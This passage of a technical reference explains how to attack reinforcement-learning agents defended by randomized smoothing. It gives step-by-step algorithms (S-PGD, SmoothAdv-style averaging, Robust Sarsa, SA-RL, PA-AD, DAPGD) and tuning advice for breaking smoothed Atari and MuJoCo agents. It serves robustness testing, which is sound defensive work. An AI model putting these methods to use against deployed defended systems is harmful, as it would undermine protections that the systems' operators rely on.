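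Whether the attacker can change only the newest frame or the whole stack affects both the attack and its budget. With four stored frames, a perturbation made under Kumar and colleagues' rule counts once towards $B$ but influences four decisions, so a good attack takes all four into account. An attacker that can rewrite the whole stack at every step controls 28,224 numbers instead of 7,056, and can change the same frame differently each time the agent uses it. S-PGD, as Sun and colleagues describe it, starts from the true state at every step. If that state includes old frames, this amounts to rewriting frames the agent has already seen.

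Pixels also have a valid range, from 0 to 1. Much of the Pong screen is dark, and no real image could have a black pixel lowered below 0. Clipping the altered image to the valid range can only restrict the attacker, so a certificate proved without clipping still holds. But an attack that relies on invalid values may overstate what a real attacker could do. The smoothing noise also pushes many pixels out of range, and a tester should clip the noisy image only if the agent does.

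If the attacker must also produce an ordinary 8-bit image, an $\ell_\infty$ budget below one grey level (1/255, or about 0.0039) allows no attack.

### From pixel limits to an episode budget

Sun and colleagues attack their Atari agents with $\ell_\infty$ budgets but certify them for $\ell_2$ budgets, so comparing the two requires a conversion. Their paper doesn't state the size of the Atari observations, so the calculation below assumes a single frame of 84 × 84 pixels, the size Mnih and colleagues introduced and Kumar and colleagues also used.

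If each of the 7,056 pixels changes by 0.01, the $\ell_2$ length of the perturbation is

$$0.01 \times \sqrt{84 \times 84} = 0.01 \times 84 = 0.84$$

Over 2,500 steps, the total is $0.84 \times \sqrt{2500} = 0.84 \times 50 = 42$. The table compares this total with the smallest and largest budgets in Sun and colleagues' Atari certificates. It was calculated for this reference from their published budgets.

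| Budget | $\ell_2$ length per step | $\ell_2$ length over 2,500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, 0.01 per pixel | 0.84 | 42 |
| Attack, 0.05 per pixel | 4.2 | 210 |
| Smallest certificate | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Largest certificate | 0.005 | 0.25 |

The weakest attack is allowed 168 times the largest certified budget. If the agents see four frames and the attacker can alter all of them, the attack budgets double. A smaller observation would narrow the gap but could not close it, because changing one pixel by 0.01 at every step exceeds the certified budget of 0.005.

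In an 8-bit image, the certified budgets are tiny. A total of $B = 0.25$ lets an attacker change 4,064 pixels by one grey level each, out of more than 17 million that the agent sees in an episode. More sampling would not extend the certificate to a perturbation of 0.84. At $\sigma = 0.1$, that perturbation is 8.4 standard deviations long, while a unanimous vote of 100,000 noisy copies certifies a radius of only about four standard deviations. For Atari, the certificates and the usual attacks therefore concern very different attackers, and neither can replace the other.

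The simulated robots show the same mismatch on a smaller scale. Sun and colleagues certify $\ell_2$ budgets of 0.002 to 0.01 per step for Walker and Hopper, which gives $B$ from 0.063 to 0.316 over 1,000 steps. But their attacks can change each number in the observation by up to 0.075.

### The usual budgets

The robot tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Many of the budgets in use come from Zhang and colleagues, though later papers have changed some. All the values below are per-step $\ell_\infty$ limits.

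| Task | Zhang and colleagues (2020) | Sun and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 1/255 (0.0039) | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Walker | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Ant | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| HalfCheetah | – | 0.15 |
| InvertedPendulum | 0.3 | – |
| Reacher | 1.5 | – |

One table in the 2020 paper gives 0.05 for Hopper instead of 0.075, so a tester who copies that budget should state which value they used. For Walker, the newer budget is 1.5 times the original, so the two papers' rewards under attack are not comparable, even if the attack has the same name.

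An $\epsilon$ of 0.05 also means different things in Atari and in MuJoCo. In Atari it is a twentieth of the range from black to white, or almost 13 grey levels. The MuJoCo budgets apply to normalized observations, in which each number has been scaled by its standard deviation. If a joint angle has a standard deviation of 0.4 radians, a budget of 0.05 allows a change of 0.02 radians. For a speed with a standard deviation of 2 metres per second, it allows a change of 0.1 metres per second. Two agents trained on different data may scale the same sensor differently, so the same $\epsilon$ may allow different physical changes.

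The same budget is also more severe on some MuJoCo tasks than on others. In the widely used versions, Hopper's observation has 11 numbers and Humanoid's has 376, so a perturbation of up to 0.075 per number can reach an $\ell_2$ length of 0.25 on Hopper and 1.45 on Humanoid. Sun and colleagues used this budget for the maximal action difference attack, which tries to push the agent's action as far as possible from its original choice. An ordinary PPO agent kept 72% of its clean reward on Hopper and 65% on Walker, but only 36% on Humanoid (calculated for this reference from the published rewards). Humanoid's larger observation is probably part of the reason, though balance may also be harder to recover after a bad action.

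## Build an attack on a smoothed agent with discrete actions

Once the agent's rule and the attacker's budget are fixed, the tester needs an algorithm that finds a harmful perturbation at each step. The perturbation has to work across many possible draws of the noise. Ordinary PGD instead looks for one that changes the action on the observation without noise, which the agent never feeds to its network.

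### Why ordinary PGD can fail

Cohen and colleagues point out that the distributions of clean and noisy images hardly overlap once $\sigma$ is moderately high, so a network trained on one may behave unpredictably on the other. Kumar and colleagues' agents, for example, were never trained on clean frames, but ordinary PGD would compute the gradient at a clean frame.

If the agent uses a denoiser, an attack that leaves it out follows the gradient of the wrong function, because the denoiser may remove some perturbations and let others through. Including the denoiser but not the noise is not much better, because S-DQN's denoiser was trained only on noisy images and may alter clean ones in unexpected ways.

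The vote count also has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. If three of five copies vote for "up", a tiny change to the observation almost always leaves the count at three. The attacker therefore replaces each copy's vote with a quantity that changes gradually, usually the output of the softmax, the formula that Huang and colleagues used to turn a DQN's scores into probabilities.

### A failure in one dimension

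An invented example shows how ordinary PGD can make things worse for the attacker. The observation is a single number, currently 0, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.05. The smoothing noise has $\sigma = 0.1$. The network picks action B if its input lies between 0.02 and 0.04 or below −0.04, and action A otherwise.

Without noise, the network picks A at 0, and the nearest input at which it picks B is 0.02. If the scores slope towards that boundary, ordinary PGD moves right and ends up somewhere in the strip, say at 0.03. The bare network picks B there, so a tester who checked the attack on the bare network would record a success.

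| Perturbation | Action of the bare network | Share of noisy copies that pick B | Chance that a vote of five copies picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 42% | 35% |
| +0.03 (ordinary attack) | B | 32% | 19% |
| −0.05 (smoothed attack) | B | 60% | 68% |

The ordinary attack has made the smoothed agent more likely to pick A. The strip between 0.02 and 0.04 is only a fifth of a standard deviation wide, so it contains about 8% of the noisy copies whether or not the attacker centres them on it. Most of the votes for B come from inputs below −0.04. Moving the input right cuts the share of copies in that region from 34% to 24%, while moving it left to −0.05 raises the share to 54%.

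An attack that includes the noise moves in the right direction from the start. At 0, the share of noisy copies that pick B rises by about 3.5 percentage points for every 0.01 that the attacker moves left. It passes one half at about −0.0225, which uses less than half the budget. How often a real network behaves like this depends on how irregularly its decisions change over distances of about $\sigma$. If they change smoothly over that distance, both attacks may find much the same perturbation.

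### Averaging the gradient over the noise

The standard way to include the noise is expectation over transformation. If a defence applies a random change $t$ to its input before the network $f$ processes it, the attacker works on the average output and uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right]$$

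For a smoothed agent, $t(x) = x + z$, where $z$ is random noise. The attacker draws several noise vectors, computes a gradient for each and steps along the average gradient.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes two defences for image classifiers that were first tested without proper averaging over their randomness. The first randomly switched off some of the network's units, and its inventors had tested it with a single step along a gradient from one random draw. Averaging the gradient over ten draws at every step, and fixing a numerical fault, lowered its accuracy to 0% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031. The second randomly resized and padded the image. Its inventors had attacked it using a small, fixed set of random patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and had dismissed a larger search as "computationally impossible". Their attack had overfitted to those patterns,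 and sampling new ones during the attack lowered the accuracy to 0%.

The same work explains how to handle a denoiser. If the denoiser is a smooth function, as S-DQN's neural network is, the attacker can usually differentiate through it. If it has no useful gradient, the attacker still runs it in the forward pass but computes the gradient as if it returned its input unchanged, because its output resembles its input. The forward pass must use the real defence, since using an approximation in both directions failed completely against one defence and worked far less well against another.

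### SmoothAdv: the log of an average

The attack in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, called SmoothAdv, applies this averaging to Gaussian smoothing and settles what exactly to average. Let $p(o)$ be the softmax probability that the network gives to the agent's current action on input $o$. SmoothAdv, with actions in place of image labels, maximizes the log of an average:

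$$-\log \mathbb{E}_z\left[p(o + \delta + z)\right]$$

The earlier attack by Cohen and colleagues maximized an average of logs:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[-\log p(o + \delta + z)\right]$$

The formulas look alike but can rank perturbations differently. Suppose there are two actions and three noisy copies, and the attacker must choose between perturbations X and Y. The table gives the probability of the current action on each copy, and a copy counts as a vote for that action if the probability is above one half.

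| Perturbation | Probability of the current action on each copy | Votes for the current action | Log of the average | Average of the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0 of 3 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Y | 0.8, 0.8, 0.001 | 2 of 3 | 0.63 | 2.45 |

Only X changes the vote. The log of the average correctly scores X higher, but the average of the logs scores Y much higher, because a single copy where the current action has almost zero probability adds a huge loss.

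The gradients differ in the same way. With two actions, each copy's gradient with respect to the gap between the actions' scores is proportional to $1 - p$ under the average of logs and to $p(1 - p)$ under the log of the average. For perturbation Y, the copy that has already switched contributes 71% of the total gradient under the average of logs, although nothing more can be gained from it. Under the log of the average it contributes 0.3%, so nearly all of the gradient comes from the two copies that still have to switch.

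The attacker estimates SmoothAdv's gradient by replacing the expectation with an average over $m$ noise draws. The estimate is biased for any finite $m$ but approaches the true gradient as $m$ grows. In tests on Cohen and colleagues' smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers, SmoothAdv with one draw was weaker than ordinary PGD on the unsmoothed network. It became stronger with more draws, with no noticeable gain beyond 128.

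There is also a way to work with the votes themselves and no softmax. A result called Stein's lemma gives the gradient of the expected vote from the votes alone:

$$\nabla_o\, \mathbb{E}_z\left[v(o+z)\right] = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\frac{z}{\sigma^2}\, v(o+z)\right]$$

Here $v$ is 1 if the copy votes for the current action and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased and needs no gradient of the network, but SmoothAdv performed poorly with it, probably because the estimate is noisy. A rough calculation supports this. For an 84 × 84 frame with $\sigma = 0.1$ and an evenly split vote, the gradient's length is at most about 4. Spread over 7,056 pixels, that is at most about 0.05 for a typical pixel. The random error from one draw is about 7 per pixel, so it takes roughly 20,000 draws to reduce the error to 0.05.

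### How sharp the softmax should be

The softmax approximates a vote well only if it gives most of the probability to the top action. A classifier's softmax often does this because training pushes the probability of the right label towards 1. A DQN's scores are estimates of future reward, and its training doesn't make them suitable for a softmax. With the earlier Pong scores of 1.30 for "up", 1.28 for "stay" and 0.90 for "down", the network's whole vote goes to "up", but the softmax gives "up" only 38%, "stay" 37% and "down" 25%.

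The remedy is to multiply the scores by a constant $\beta$ before applying the softmax:

$$p_a = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(o,a))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\beta\, Q(o,b))}$$

As $\beta$ grows, the average softmax probabilities approach the true vote shares. A small $\beta$ can make the stand-in pick the wrong winner, as in the earlier example of five noisy copies of a Pong picture, where "up" won the vote with three copies out of five but "stay" had the highest average score. With $\beta = 1$, the average softmax probability is 0.33 for "up" and 0.38 for "stay", so the stand-in ranks "stay" first, as an averaging agent would. With $\beta = 20$, the probabilities are 0.53 and 0.27, much closer to the true shares of 0.6 and 0.2.

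If $\beta$ is too large, the stand-in's gradient vanishes on every copy where one action is clearly ahead, which is the problem the stand-in was meant to solve. The SmoothAdv paper used $\beta = 1$ and left other values as an open question. For a DQN, a tester can start with a $\beta$ that gives about 1 or 2 when multiplied by the typical gap between the top two scores, then try values several times larger and smaller.

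### The 2021 attack on policy smoothing

Kumar and colleagues adapted SmoothAdv to reinforcement learning early on, to test their own policy-smoothing agents. They started from an attack on undefended DQNs with an $\ell_2$ budget $B$ for the whole episode, so their algorithm also has to decide when an attack is worth the budget it uses.

At each step, the algorithm computes the scores on the true observation and targets only actions whose score is at least $\lambda_Q$ below the best. With the scores 1.30, 1.28 and 0.90 and a threshold of 0.1, "down" is a target but "stay" is not, because making the agent stay put would hardly harm it. For each target, the algorithm runs PGD in steps of length 0.01 to raise that action's softmax probability, and stops as soon as the agent would take the action. It then chooses the most harmful target it can reach within the remaining budget. If it can't reach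 any, it leaves the observation unchanged and saves the budget for later steps.

Stopping early also uses less of the budget. The squared lengths of the perturbations add up over an episode, so a perturbation of length 0.03 reduces a remaining budget of 0.25 only to $\sqrt{0.25^2 - 0.03^2} = 0.248$. The best threshold depends on the game and on the scale of the scores, so Kumar and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for one-round Pong, and 4 to 10 for Cartpole, where an agent that sees five frames balances a pole on a cart.

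For smoothed agents, the attack replaced every score with its average over 128 noise draws, and every gradient with the gradient of that average. Each attack kept the same 128 noise vectors for all its PGD steps, as SmoothAdv does. For frames already in the agent's memory, it used the noise the agent had actually added, which the rules allowed the attacker to know.

The attack seemed to fail, since the smoothed agents kept far more reward than their certificates guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificates were too cautious or the attack was too weak. They suggest that one contributing factor is that a smoothed classifier answers according to its average output, while a policy-smoothing agent acts on a single draw of noise. Even if the attack gives the target action the highest average score, the agent may do something else because of the noise it draws.

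In the example of five noisy copies, "stay" has the highest average score, so the attack would treat "stay" as the agent's next action. But an agent that acts on one of those copies at random would move up three times in five. Kumar and colleagues in effect aimed their attack at an agent that averages scores, as CROP does, and then tested it on one that doesn't.

An objective that fits a one-draw agent is the expected value of the action it will take:

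$$\min_\delta \sum_a P_z(a \mid o + \delta)\, Q(o, a)$$

$P_z(a \mid o+\delta)$ is the chance, over the noise, that the agent takes action $a$, and the attacker can estimate it with a sharp softmax. The scores $Q(o,a)$ come from the true observation and should be averaged over the noise if the agent was trained on noisy frames. This objective rewards every increase in the chance of a bad action, so it has no natural stopping point. In the one-dimensional example, B becomes the most likely action at −0.0225, where a one-draw agent picks it half the time. Going on to −0.05 raises this to 60% but uses about five times as much of the squared budget. With an episode budget, the attacker has to decide whether to use the extra budget for those ten percentage points at this step or save it for a later one.

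Two other features may have weakened the attack. It reuses the same 128 noise vectors, which makes its steps more stable but risks overfitting to them, and the attack on random resizing failed because it overfit to a few patterns. It also considers only the next action, although in Kumar and colleagues' Pong and Freeway tests an altered frame stays in the agent's memory for four decisions. Nobody has established how much each of these problems contributed, so the results are only weak evidence that these agents are robust beyond their certificates.

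### S-PGD, line by line

S-PGD, from Sun and colleagues, is a simpler attack. It has a fixed budget for each step, so it doesn't need to decide when to attack. Sun and colleagues designed it because Wu and colleagues had tested their smoothed DQNs with ordinary PGD, which turned out to be a weak test of S-DQN. At each step of the game, S-PGD works as follows:

1. Run the agent's own vote on the true observation $s$ and call the winner $a^*$. This action stays fixed for the rest of the attack.
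2. Start the altered observation $\hat{s}$ at $s$.
3. Draw one new noise vector $z$ and add it to $\hat{s}$.
4. Pass $\hat{s} + z$ through the denoiser and the Q-network, and compute the cross-entropy loss of $a^*$:

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp Q(D(\hat{s} + z), a^*)}{\sum_a \exp Q(D(\hat{s} + z), a)}$$

5. Compute the gradient of $L$ with respect to $\hat{s}$, through both networks.
6. Move $\hat{s}$ in the direction that raises $L$, keeping the total change within the $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ budget.
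7. Go back to line 3 until the chosen number of iterations is complete, then show $\hat{s}$ to the agent, which adds its own fresh noise.

Line 1 can pick the wrong action as $a^*$ when the vote is close. If the true shares are 60% and 40%, a vote of five copies picks the less likely action 32% of the time. S-PGD then pushes the agent away from that action and towards the one it would usually have taken. The attacker can avoid this by using many more copies to find $a^*$ than the agent uses to act.

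The loss in line 4 rises if any other action gains on $a^*$. For the scores 1.30, 1.28 and 0.90 with $a^*$ = "up", it is 0.97. Following its gradient lowers the score of "up" with weight 0.62 and raises the scores of "stay" and "down" with weights 0.37 and 0.25. Part of each step therefore goes toward raising "down", which is too far behind to win the vote. With $\beta = 50$, practically the whole step would go toward closing the gap between "up" and "stay". Unlike Kumar and colleagues' attack, S-PGD doesn't take into account which of the other actions would do the most harm.

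The order of operations in line 6 also matters. Sun and colleagues' pseudocode projects the gradient onto the budget and then adds it to $\hat{s}$. Read literally, this limits the size of each move but not the total change, so ten moves of size 0.05 could change a pixel by 0.5. A correct implementation projects the difference between $\hat{s}$ and $s$ onto the budget after every move.

Because S-PGD uses one new draw in each iteration, its steps follow, on average, the gradient of an average of logs. SmoothAdv's inventors warned against this objective, and SmoothAdv was weaker than ordinary PGD when it used one draw. Yet in Sun and colleagues' tests, S-PGD reduced S-DQN's reward more than ordinary PGD did, especially in Freeway and RoadRunner. These results may not conflict. SmoothAdv, as described, keeps its draw for the whole attack, so with one draw it attacks a single noisy copy, while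 S-PGD attacks a new copy in each iteration and so averages over the noise. An average of logs may also be good enough when the softmax probabilities are moderate, since it differs most from SmoothAdv's objective when some copies have probabilities close to 0.

Sun and colleagues did not compare S-PGD with an attack on the log of the average. Their pseudocode takes a number of samples $M$ as input but does not use it in the loop. A tester can easily add that comparison by drawing $m$ noise vectors in line 3 and replacing the loss with the negative log of the average probability.

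The table adapts the objective to each rule for discrete actions.

| How the agent acts | What the attack should change | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| On one noisy copy | The chance of a harmful action | Average a sharp softmax over many draws, and keep the noise already in stored frames |
| By averaging scores | The gap between the top two average scores | Average the clipped scores directly, with no softmax |
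| By a vote | The share of copies that choose the current action | Average a sharp softmax over many draws, and include any denoiser |

The averaging agent is the easiest to attack with gradients because an average of scores already changes smoothly. But a score outside the clipping range has no gradient, so if many copies' scores are clipped, the attacker may need to keep the clipping in the forward pass and ignore it when computing the gradient.

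### Draws, iterations, step size and restarts

Sun and colleagues don't state S-PGD's step size, how many iterations it used or whether it restarted from random points. Anyone who wants to reproduce their numbers can take these settings from their public code, but someone testing a different agent has to choose new ones.

The attack must at least be able to reach the edge of its budget $\epsilon$. SmoothAdv's version of PGD runs $T$ iterations with a step size of $2\epsilon/T$, so the steps add up to twice the budget, as they do with Kumar and colleagues' settings. For a budget of 0.05 and 20 iterations, the step size is 0.005.

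When gradients are noisy, steps that add up to $2\epsilon$ may not move a pixel far enough. Suppose one draw gives the right sign for a pixel 60% of the time. The wrong steps cancel many of the right ones, so the pixel moves only about $0.4\epsilon$ in the right direction. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, averaging 16 draws raises the chance of the right sign to 84%, and averaging 128 raises it to 99.8%. Alternatively, the attacker can keep one draw per iteration and run many more iterations. S-PGD with 20 iterations and one draw per iteration uses only 20 noise vectors, so its settings deserve more scrutiny than those of ordinary PGD.

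More draws take more time. S-DQN processes 100 noisy copies in 0.115 seconds on Sun and colleagues' hardware. If computing a gradient takes three times as long as computing the scores alone, an attack with 20 iterations of 16 draws needs about 1.1 seconds per step, or 46 minutes for an episode of 2,500 steps. These attack times were calculated for this reference from the published speed. They are a reason to tune the attack on a few hundred stored observations before running whole episodes. Slower attacks don't make the agent any safer, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues, and that paper's own attacks ran for between 100 and 10,000 iterations, until they stopped improving.

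The tester can use those stored observations to measure how far the attack moves the vote. For each observation, a thousand new noise draws give the share of copies that pick each action, to within about three percentage points. The draws must be new because the attack may have overfitted to the noise vectors it used. If the perturbation works on those vectors but not on new ones, the attack needs more draws or fresh ones in each iteration. The tester then raises the attack's number of draws, its number of iterations and $\beta$ in turn until the shares stop changing.

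The fresh draws also make restarts useful. The attacker runs the attack from several random points within the budget and keeps the perturbation that moves the vote furthest on new noise. One of the starting points should be the result of ordinary PGD, since any attacker who knows the network can compute it. Noise smooths out small bumps in the network's behaviour, so restarts may help less than they do against an undefended agent. In the one-dimensional example, the share of B rises steadily from right to left across the whole budget, so every starting point leads to the same perturbation. Real observations have thousands of dimensions, and different starting points may lead to different ones.

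*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) grades successful attacks on a smoothed classifier by the certified radius around the altered input, within which the classifier is guaranteed to keep giving the wrong answer. In the one-dimensional example, B wins 60% of the noisy copies at −0.05, which certifies a radius of about 0.025. This is slightly less than the true distance to the point where A regains the majority, 0.0275. If an agent uses few noisy copies, a larger radius means the wrong action wins the vote more reliably.

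### Signs that an attack is too weak

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five signs that a gradient attack is not working properly. They come from work on image classifiers, and the table adapts them to a smoothed agent.

| Warning sign | What to run |
|---|---|
| One step works better than many | The same attack with a single step of full size |
| An attack that can't see the network works better | Perturbations computed on a separately trained agent |
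| A huge budget still doesn't succeed | A budget of 1 per pixel, which lets the attacker show the agent any picture at all |
| Random changes work where gradients fail | Many random perturbations of full size, judged on fresh noise |
| A larger budget does no more damage | The same attack at several budgets |

For smoothed agents, a sixth check is to compare the smoothed attack with the ordinary one. The smoothed attack should never do worse, because an attacker who knows about the noise could always use the ordinary perturbation. If it does worse by more than chance would explain, as SmoothAdv did with one draw, it needs better settings.

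With agents, these signs can also be false alarms. In Pong, S-PGD left S-DQN with 16.6 points at a budget of 0.04 but 18.4 at 0.05. The best attack at 0.05 can't be weaker than the best at 0.04, so either S-PGD missed the better perturbations or the difference is due to chance. With five episodes and standard deviations of 4.4 and 2.1 points, chance is plausible, and running more episodes would show which explanation is right. An agent that ignores the picture, as RadialDQN with noise probably did in Freeway, also loses no more at a larger budget. A tester can rule this out by checking that the agent takes different actions on different clean observations.

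*Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) reports that, by 2022, researchers who proposed randomized defences had to show that they had looked for these five signs. Popovic and colleagues object that many of these researchers treated a clean result as proof. An attack can show none of the signs and still be weak, so finding none justifies running the full test but not claiming that the agent is robust.

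### Later attacks and replications

A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no independent replication of S-PGD and no newer gradient attack made for smoothed agents with discrete actions, though a longer search might find one. The evidence so far that S-PGD beats ordinary PGD comes from one research group, which tested its own defence on three Atari games. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) credits a 2024 smoothing strategy with addressing overestimated robustness, but only in its survey of earlier work. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* lists attacks on observations that include gradient attacks, learned attackers and one that exploits correlations between successive steps, but it doesn't describe any of these as designed for smoothing.

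One other attack has been tested against policy smoothing. *Illusory Attacks* (2022) used Kumar and colleagues' code to defend agents against perturbations meant to be hard to detect statistically. In one version, the attacker replaces the first observation with its mirror image around the average starting state. The false observation looks as likely as the true one, but the change can be far larger than the budgets in smoothing tests, so the outcome provides little evidence about small perturbations.

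## Attack agents with continuous actions and train an attacker

A walking robot's policy outputs a force for each joint, and an altered observation shifts all the forces a little, so an attacker can't just switch the robot from one action to another. The attacker has to decide which shift to aim for, and the largest shift isn't always the most harmful.

### A different action is not always a worse one

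Suppose one perturbation changes the ankle force of a robot's lifted leg by 0.6, while another changes the hip force of its standing leg by 0.2. The first change is three times as large but has little effect, because the foot is in the air. The second makes the robot stumble a few steps later.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* gives a real example of this. An ordinary PPO agent on the Walker robot earned a reward of 4,620 without an attack. Maximal action difference (MAD), an attack that changes the action as much as possible, reduced the reward to 4,469. Robust Sarsa, which looks for actions that lead to low future reward, reduced it to 914 with the same budget. On Humanoid, the two attacks were almost equally strong. MAD reduced the reward from 5,271 to 1,140 and Robust Sarsa reduced it to 1,036, perhaps because almost any large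 change makes that robot fall.

Results also vary between agents. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, MAD removed 36% of another PPO agent's reward on Walker, compared with 3% for the first agent at the same budget of 0.05.

### Maximal action difference

Let $\mu(o)$ be the mean action that the policy network outputs and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the Gaussian from which the agent draws its action in training. MAD looks for the perturbation within the budget that maximizes

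$$\left(\mu(o+\delta) - \mu(o)\right)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \left(\mu(o+\delta) - \mu(o)\right)$$

If the joints have independent noise, this means dividing each joint's change by its standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them up. A change of 0.1 in a joint with a standard deviation of 0.1 counts as 1, while a change of 0.2 in a joint with a standard deviation of 0.5 counts as 0.16.

The sum is zero at the true observation and can't be negative, so its gradient there is zero, and gradient ascent that starts there never moves. The original MAD attack avoids this with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds a little random noise to each gradient step. Starting from a random point inside the budget also works. MAD needs no training and no information about rewards, so it is a good first test.

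### Robust Sarsa

To aim for low reward, an attacker needs to know how good each action is. Given a network $Q(o,a)$ that estimates the future reward after action $a$, the attacker can repeat the step

$$o^{k+1} = \Pi\left(o^k - \eta\, \nabla_{o^k} Q(o, \mu(o^k))\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The first argument of $Q$ stays at the true observation $o$, because the robot's real position doesn't change. An earlier attack used the altered observation there by mistake, and correcting this made it more successful.

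PPO doesn't train such a network. It only learns how good each state is, and an attacker who minimizes that value finds an observation that looks like a bad situation, to which the agent may respond with a perfectly good action. On Walker, this attack left 4,589 of the 4,620 points. Robust Sarsa therefore trains its own $Q$:

1. Run the agent without an attack and record each observation $o$, action $a$ and immediate reward $r$, together with the next observation $o'$ and the next action $a'$.
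2. Train $Q$ on these records by minimizing

$$\sum_i \left[r_i + \gamma Q(o'_i, a'_i) - Q(o_i, a_i)\right]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat{a} \text{ near } a_i} \left[Q(o_i, \hat{a}) - Q(o_i, a_i)\right]^2$$

3. Freeze $Q$ and use it in the gradient attack above.

The first sum is the Bellman condition, with the action the agent took next in place of the best one. The second penalizes a $Q$ that changes sharply when the action changes slightly, for example by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without this penalty, $Q$ may contain false dips that lead the attack towards harmless actions. If $\lambda$ is too large, $Q$ becomes too flat to show clearly which action is worse, so the attacker has to tune $\lambda$.

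Because the records come from runs without an attack, $Q$ estimates the future reward if the attack stops after the current step. Robust Sarsa therefore can't find perturbations that do damage only when combined over several steps. Against a smoothed agent, the tester should record the runs with the smoothing noise on and average the gradient in step 3 over the noise.

### Training a second agent as the attacker

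The learned attacker from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, usually called SA-RL or the optimal attack, can plan such a series. From the attacker's point of view, a victim with a fixed policy is just part of the game. The attacker's action is the perturbation, and its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. An optimal policy for this new game is an optimal attack, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can look for one:

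1. The attacker's network receives the true state and outputs a perturbation.
2. The program clips the perturbation to the budget and shows the altered observation to the victim.
3. The victim acts, and the simulator returns a reward $r$ and the next state.
4. The attacker records $-r$ as its own reward.
5. After a batch of steps, PPO updates the attacker's network, and the loop starts again.

The table shows average rewards of ordinary PPO agents under four attacks with the same budget on each robot.

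| Robot | Clean | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

Under Robust Sarsa, Ant and HalfCheetah nearly stop moving. SA-RL makes them walk backwards, so they lose points at every step. Both attacks may beat MAD partly because of extra tuning, since their results are the lowest from several settings. SA-RL is also optimal only in theory. Its trained network may be far from the best attack, so the victim's reward under SA-RL is only an upper limit on its worst-case reward.

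SA-RL suits smoothed agents because it needs no gradients from the victim. Its theory allows the victim to act randomly, so fresh smoothing noise can be treated as part of the environment's randomness. The tester only has to train the attacker against the complete agent, including its noise and median. The drawback is that the search is large, because the attacker must learn a value for every number in the observation, and Humanoid has 376 of them.

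### PA-AD splits the work in two

PA-AD, a 2022 attack by Yanchao Sun and others (not the group behind S-PPO), makes this search smaller. As Sun and colleagues describe it, a learned "director" looks at the state and picks a direction $d$ in which to push the action. One FGSM step then finds a perturbation that pushes the action that way. In simplified form:

$$\delta = \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_o\, d^\top \mu(o)\right)$$

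Only the director learns from rewards. For Humanoid, which has 17 joint controls, the director chooses 17 numbers instead of 376. But PA-AD needs access to the victim's gradients and relies on a single gradient step to carry out the director's choice.

The smoothed version, S-PA-AD, adds the agent's noise to this gradient step:

$$\delta = \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_o\, \mathbb{E}_z\left[d^\top \mu(o+z)\right]\right)$$

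PA-AD takes only this one step, so later steps can't correct a wrong sign, and a tester should average over many draws of $z$.

Sun and colleagues also tried both versions on S-DQN, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05. In Freeway, the agent scored 13.0 under S-PA-AD and 19.8 under ordinary PA-AD. In Pong it scored 18.6 and 19.4, respectively, and in RoadRunner it scored 0 under both. But S-PGD, which doesn't learn or plan ahead, cut the Freeway score to 6.6, so the learned attacker was well short of the best possible attack in that game.

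### DAPGD compares whole action distributions

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, return to attacks without training. They start from a weakness in the usual way of applying PGD to a policy that acts at random. That version draws one action from the true observation and one from the altered observation, then increases the difference between them. Its gradient depends partly on the luck of the draw. Their attack, distribution-aware PGD (DAPGD), compares the full action distributions by their Bhattacharyya distance, which grows as they overlap less:

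$$J = -\ln \int \sqrt{\pi(a \mid o+\delta)\, \pi(a \mid o)}\; da$$

DAPGD adds noise of standard deviation 0.001 to the observation, then takes 50 or 100 sign steps of 2/255 under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1. The projection step in the published pseudocode mistakenly adds the clipped difference to the altered observation, which would take the perturbation over the budget. A correct implementation adds it to the true observation.

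The tests used a simulated car in three navigation tasks. The table gives the average reward under each attack, using whichever of 50 or 100 iterations made the attack stronger. TPGD, the strongest of the seven rival attacks, is a form of PGD that normally also compares whole output distributions.

| Task | Clean | PGD | TPGD | DAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 26.0 | 23.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |
| Circle | 42.1 | 40.9 | 33.8 | 33.4 |
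| Button | 9.1 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.4 |

Duan and colleagues report that DAPGD removed on average 18.67% more reward than the best competing attack. The gain was 6.5% in Goal, 4.8% in Circle and 44.7% in Button (calculated for this reference from the published rewards), so most of the average gain comes from Button. Comparing distributions clearly works better than comparing single sampled actions, but the choice of distance seems to matter less.

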